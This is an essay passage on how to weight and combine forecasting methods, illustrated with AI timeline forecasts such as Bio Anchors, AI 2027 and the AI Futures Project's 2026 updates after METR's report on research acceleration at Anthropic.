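A forecaster can rarely explain why a method should get a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the difference can matter a lot. Suppose one method spreads its probability evenly from 2027 to 2029, and another spreads it evenly from 2030 to 2050. If the first method gets a weight of 0.4, the median of the combined forecast is about 2033.3. If it gets 0.6, the median is about 2028.7.

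The median jumps because it crosses the gap between the ranges. The mean moves only about half as far, from 2035.2 to 2032.8, and the probability of arrival by 2040 rises from 70% to 80%. Reporting only a median hides how much the forecast depends on the weights, so it is better to publish the whole distribution, or at least the result under two or three sets of weights.

Forecasters can instead weight every method equally, which works surprisingly well. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces the theory of optimal weights to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who chose weights to minimize the variance of the combined error. When the errors are independent, that means weighting each method by the inverse of its error variance, so a method with twice the variance gets half the weight. But forecasters have to estimate the variances and correlations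 from past forecasts, and mistakes in those estimates can make the weighted forecast less accurate than a simple average.

Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, and it still appears in recent work. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that learned how to combine two standard forecasting models beat their plain average in only about 49 to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. *From Many Models, One* (2025) cites a result by Elliott and Liao that the potential gain from optimal weights can be small even before accounting for estimation error. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), the puzzle also applies to combined probability distributions and persists when the fixed weights are far from optimal.

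In one exception, *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) combined forecasts of the season's first hard freeze, and equal weights did worse than most of the alternatives.

These studies compare equal weights with weights that a formula learned from data, not with weights chosen by intuition. They still suggest that a forecaster without a track record for any method should start with nearly equal weights. In the invented example, equal weights give 40% instead of 49%, and the forecaster should be able to explain the extra nine points. Equal weighting also requires deciding what counts as one method. If the forecaster replaces the trend line with two similar ones that both give 70%, the equally weighted forecast rises from 40% to 47.5%.

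### Weight for a method that is probably wrong

The speaker in Kokotajlo's example gives a compelling model only half the weight. Whether that is wise depends on what gets the other half. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example discovers that most of the past cases don't resemble the milestone. Dropping them and rescaling the other weights gives 59%. Keeping them just for variety leaves the forecast at 49%, ten points lower without good reason.

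A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gave a more extreme example. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at one in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The average is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket a great investment. The post's main argument doesn't cover this case, since everyone knows which answer is wrong.

But the outlier is sometimes better informed than the others. Another commenter imagined asking for the chance of catching a virus with a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people make a rough estimate of one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says one in ten. These are the same numbers as in the lottery case, so no formula that uses only the numbers can give a good answer in both cases. The forecaster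 has to look at how each method reached its answer.

A method that looks wrong can still deserve a little weight, matched to the chance that the forecaster has misjudged it.

### Changing the weights as evidence comes in

If the weights are probabilities that each method is the right one, Bayes' rule determines how they should change. The forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability that the method gave to what actually happened, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the three methods also yield forecasts for an easier milestone with an earlier date, and AI reaches it:

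| Method | Old weight | Forecast for the easier milestone | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Expert survey | 0.3 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Past cases | 0.2 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.07 |

If the methods' answers on the main milestone stay the same, the mixture rises from 49% to 58%. If AI had missed the easier milestone, the past cases would have had the largest weight, 0.39, and the mixture would have fallen to 36%. This works only if the forecaster writes down each method's forecasts in advance, and many methods for predicting AI yield few forecasts that anyone can check soon.

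Statisticians call this procedure Bayesian model averaging. It assumes that exactly one of the models is right. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, describes it as "soft model selection" because the forecaster spreads weight across the models only until there is enough data to pick one. In his example, three circles overlap, and a point belongs to a group if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is a model that predicts that the points inside it belong to the group. Giving each circle one vote classifies every point correctly. Bayesian model averaging gradually puts all its weight on one circle, so its predictions get worse as data accumulate. Minka says this would happen even if two models had error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

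The weights can shift very quickly. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, calculate that a model with 95 correct answers out of 100 gets 17 times the weight of one with 94. They compared several ways of combining ten decision trees, simple models that classify cases by a series of tests, on 50 datasets:

| Approach | Average accuracy |
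|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.64% |
| A single tree | 82.37% |
| One vote per tree | 82.79% |
| Bayesian model combination | 83.93% |

Bayesian model combination applies Bayes' rule to whole sets of weights to estimate which blend of trees best fits the data, whereas model averaging estimates which single tree is right. Muehlhauser preferred the word "combination" because of this distinction. The differences in results are modest, and a single dataset accounts for about half of the gap between model averaging and simple voting. But when the researchers built a task in which one component was exactly right, model averaging had an error rate of 0.006, against 0.071 for equal votes.

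For AI forecasts, a blend is usually the more realistic assumption, because a trend line, a survey and a set of past cases are all likely to be somewhat wrong. Bayes' rule is still a useful guide to which way the weights should move, and with only a few results it won't concentrate them much. The danger of relying too heavily on one method grows when someone scores the methods on a long list of similar questions and gives the top scorer nearly all the weight.

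### Averaging whole worldviews

Some methods come from people whose worldviews differ so much that their answers are hard to compare. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Richard Ngo (2022) warns against averaging such views one variable at a time. In his example, one worldview implies that an applicant will probably get into MIT but regret going, while another implies that the applicant has almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. Averaging the answers to each question separately suggests a decent chance of a decent outcome, which is better than either worldview predicts.

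Suppose the first worldview gives an applicant a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy if admitted, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Both imply a 9% chance that the applicant gets in and is happy, but averaging each step first gives 50% × 50% = 25%. A forecaster can make the same mistake by breaking a question into sub-questions, as Tetlock advises, and averaging the methods on each one. It is safer to work out each method's final answer and average only those.

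Ngo proposes combining advice rather than probabilities. The course of action each worldview implies is weighted by how useful that worldview's advice has been, as if the worldview had delegates in a parliament, with more weight on the decisions it treats as most important. He points out that accurate predictions don't always lead to good advice. Someone who never believes extreme claims will nearly always be right, but could miss the one or two opportunities that matter most. He also concedes that a track record is harder to collect for advice than for predictions. His proposal may well suit someone choosing a career or dividing a budget, but it doesn't replace foxy aggregation for anyone who needs a probability.

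A LessWrong commenter disagreed with Ngo's approach, arguing that most worldviews include strong claims about only a few things, so two of them seldom conflict directly. When they do, the commenter thought, the forecaster should work out where each one stops applying, and until then admit to not knowing which is wrong. Ngo agreed that this is better when there is time for it, but thought that broad worldviews still conflict in their background beliefs. An environmentalist and a neoliberal may know little about each other's subjects, yet each expects the details to support their own view.

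One way to act on the commenter's point is to set the weights separately for each question. In the invented example, suppose the survey had no question about the milestone, and the forecaster entered 40% only to fill the blank. Leaving the survey out and rescaling the other two weights gives 53%. The survey could still get its full weight on the questions that the experts answered.

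## How has it been used to forecast AI, and how has it done?

Several of the best-known forecasts of when AI will match people combine more than one method. Most of the dates they predicted are still in the future, so their record so far consists mainly of intermediate predictions and how often the forecasters have changed their minds.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone would be able to afford to train AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so she made six estimates from biology, which she called anchors, and weighted them by judgment:

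| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | It takes as much computation as a brain performs from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network can learn from very brief tasks | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The network needs longer tasks | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The network needs very long tasks | 15% |
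| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed over evolutionary history | 10% |

The other 10% covered the possibility that none of the anchors was right. The anchors' estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime to about 10⁴¹ for evolution. To turn them into dates, Cotra forecast hardware prices, spending, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation required. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

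Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the anchors had almost no bearing on AI, because an AI would not work the way a brain does. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year computers could first draw 20 watts. How much computation AI needs depends on what its designers know. If he was right, weighting the anchors differently wouldn't have helped, since none of them measured the right thing.

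In the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander found that Cotra's forecast had been close on both spending and hardware prices, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centers. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. A tenfold gain takes almost nine years at 30% a year, but only about two at 200%. Cotra had written in her report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

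Her mixture of anchors protected her against choosing the wrong one, but not against this error, because getting a date from each anchor required a similar assumption about algorithms.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Alexander and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Two models supported its timeline. One extended the trend in AI's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The other predicted when AI would master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for each way real work is harder than the benchmark.

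The forecasters' own predictions differed from the models' answers. Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, but his all-things-considered median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal soon found some. One of titotal's main targets was a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, then all the later ones, however many there are, fit into a total of

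5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it started at a minute or a day. Titotal thought that little evidence supported the curve, that it fitted past data badly, and that readers were mistaking a rough model for a rigorous one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of the technical criticisms and revised the model. They still defended acting on it, arguing that people have to plan around some best guess and that ignoring the model is also a bet. That's reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint about evidence, which also applies to the team's newer model. In January, METR (2026) noted that this model, too, was highly sensitive to how sharply the time horizon's growth would speed up, and that there was little data on this.

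The team could also forecast by comparing the AI 2027 scenario with events, estimating how fast reality was moving relative to it, and stretching the remaining dates to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on whether they averaged by category, which gave 58 to 66%, or over individual predictions, which gave 75%.

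The 65% figure also hides a lot of variation. The blog Second Thoughts objected that most of it came from benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift, the speedup AI gives to the people developing it, was only 17% of the predicted level by the *AI 2027* team's own estimate. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted level and has since moved ahead of it. Todd notes that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. He counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although its authors meant it to run somewhat faster than their median forecasts.

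### Three anchors for one model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, replaced its models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point.

Within months, though, the forecasts were moving earlier again. The main milestone was now the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These are the medians for when it will arrive:

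| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

The April change came partly from new data and partly from judgment. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

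The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, comes closest to foxy aggregation as Kokotajlo defined it five years earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had grown unhappy with relying on time horizons alone, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. They added two other ways to estimate how capable AI must be to qualify as one.

The two measures were coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and revenue. For revenue, the forecasters fitted a curve relating the leading company's revenue to a general index of AI capabilities. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They also guessed how much the company would be earning when the Automated Coder arrived. They expected revenue growth to slow and adjusted for that by judgment.

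Each author then chose weights for the three anchors, and the model combined the results into a weighted mixture. They gave coding uplift the most weight because they were less uncertain about what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

A simplified version of the uplift method shows how it works. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

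log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each guess:

| Input changed | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Requirement of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

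All of these alternatives have some basis. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in an April survey. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from the Anthropic surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The full model's median requirement was 32x.

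After running the mixture, the authors adjusted the results by hand. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for the comparison with *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Kokotajlo's final range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, was January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070.

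The three anchors gave similar dates, which surprised the authors. Lifland and colleagues called this "a somewhat encouraging sign", and Kokotajlo narrowed his forecast slightly because of it. Because he had guessed the inputs without calculating what they implied, he is less likely to have steered the methods toward the same answer, though the authors admit they may have done so unconsciously.

But the anchors differ only in how they set the threshold AI has to reach. All three use the same model to predict how fast AI will get there, with inputs guessed by the same person. Their agreement is decent evidence that the threshold is roughly right, but almost no evidence about how fast AI will reach it.

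### The November surprise

Less than three months later, an 11-week METR study of whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic provided new evidence about the speed of progress. METR's staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

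The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the models' combined benchmark score had been rising by about 15 points a year and was now rising by about 29, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and Lorica adds that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

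METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Outsiders can check the overall acceleration against a published curve, but they can't check much of the evidence for AI's share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

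Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, checked their August forecasts against this number. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. In their reconstruction of *AI 2027*, AI reaches this speedup five months later, around April 2027.

They responded by forecasting a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. At roughly this point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. They used several methods:

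| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in research taste (judgment about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much extra uplift each point of capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
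| A simple model of AI improving itself, by the researcher Tom Davidson | during 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

All the authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

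The miss is only weak evidence against averaging in general, because the three anchors hardly differed on the quantity that came as a surprise. All three relied on the same account of how much AI speeds up research before it can take over coding, and the December 2025 model had lowered that speedup. A fourth anchor based on that account would probably have missed too, but giving some weight to a rival account might have helped. If the team had given a rival account 10% of the weight, and that account had implied a 30% chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more, observing such a speedup would have raised its weight to about 45%.

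The methods on the new list are more varied. The one that gives the earliest date may be the weakest, since it keeps the model that has just failed and uses only the small share of its simulations that matched what happened. When the team also required those simulations to show a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, to match a slower start, the predicted dates moved later. The other methods rely less on that model, but nearly all of them depend on METR's report or on what Anthropic has said about its own staff and systems. If Anthropic's experience is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, most of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

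Lifland's experience shows how hard it is to correct a model by intuition. In August he was glad that he had moved his *AI 2027* forecast from the model's December 2028 to 2030, and he planned to move the new model's dates later for the same reason, though by less. If the November forecast is right, the old model predicted progress that was too slow, and his correction made his forecast less accurate.

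### Replies to the November forecast

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agreed that the findings, taken at face value, were strong evidence for shorter timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He thought many people were changing their forecasts sharply only because they had ignored earlier signs, and worried that some were now overreacting.

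The most detailed criticism came from Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but didn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. In one model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by 1.24x with no additional help from AI.

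Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up research enough to explain METR's result. His earlier calculation assumed that AI made researchers seven times as fast, which implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, their median answer was to give up 40% of their headcount. He calculates that this answer corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress being about 1.1 times as fast.

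This comparison probably understates the uplift from AI. OpenAI's question was about giving up frontier AI for an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than working without AI, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher. But his argument about experimental compute doesn't depend on the survey, and it suggests that the August forecast may have missed by less than its authors believe. If AI's contribution was closer to 1.2x than to 1.7x, the model deserves more credit than they give it, and there is less reason to trust the new dates.

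Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes the benchmarks instead. He compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the length of the tasks that AI completes inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. This gap matters most for methods that rely on time horizons. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate of acceleration, because AI could be improving twice as fast as before and still be much worse at real work than at tests.

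### Planning around a forecast

The dispute leaves open how to use forecasts that can move by a year in three months. In June 2026, before both updates, Kokotajlo recommended forecasting with trends, explicit models and scenarios. His team's record gives some support to this advice, because forecasts made by feel would have been much harder to check. The team had published a model with numbers in it, so they could work out within days how far off it had been. They could also compare events with *AI 2027* and say how many months ahead of it events now seemed to be.

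The philosopher Toby Ord argues for broad timelines, which means taking a wide range of arrival dates seriously and planning for the whole range. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

However, a wide range can still leave little room for surprises in one direction. In August, Lifland's middle 80% covered more than four decades, but only five months of it fell before the end of November 2027, the month of Kokotajlo's median. Nearly all of the extra width was on the late side, although the surprise turned out to be on the early side.
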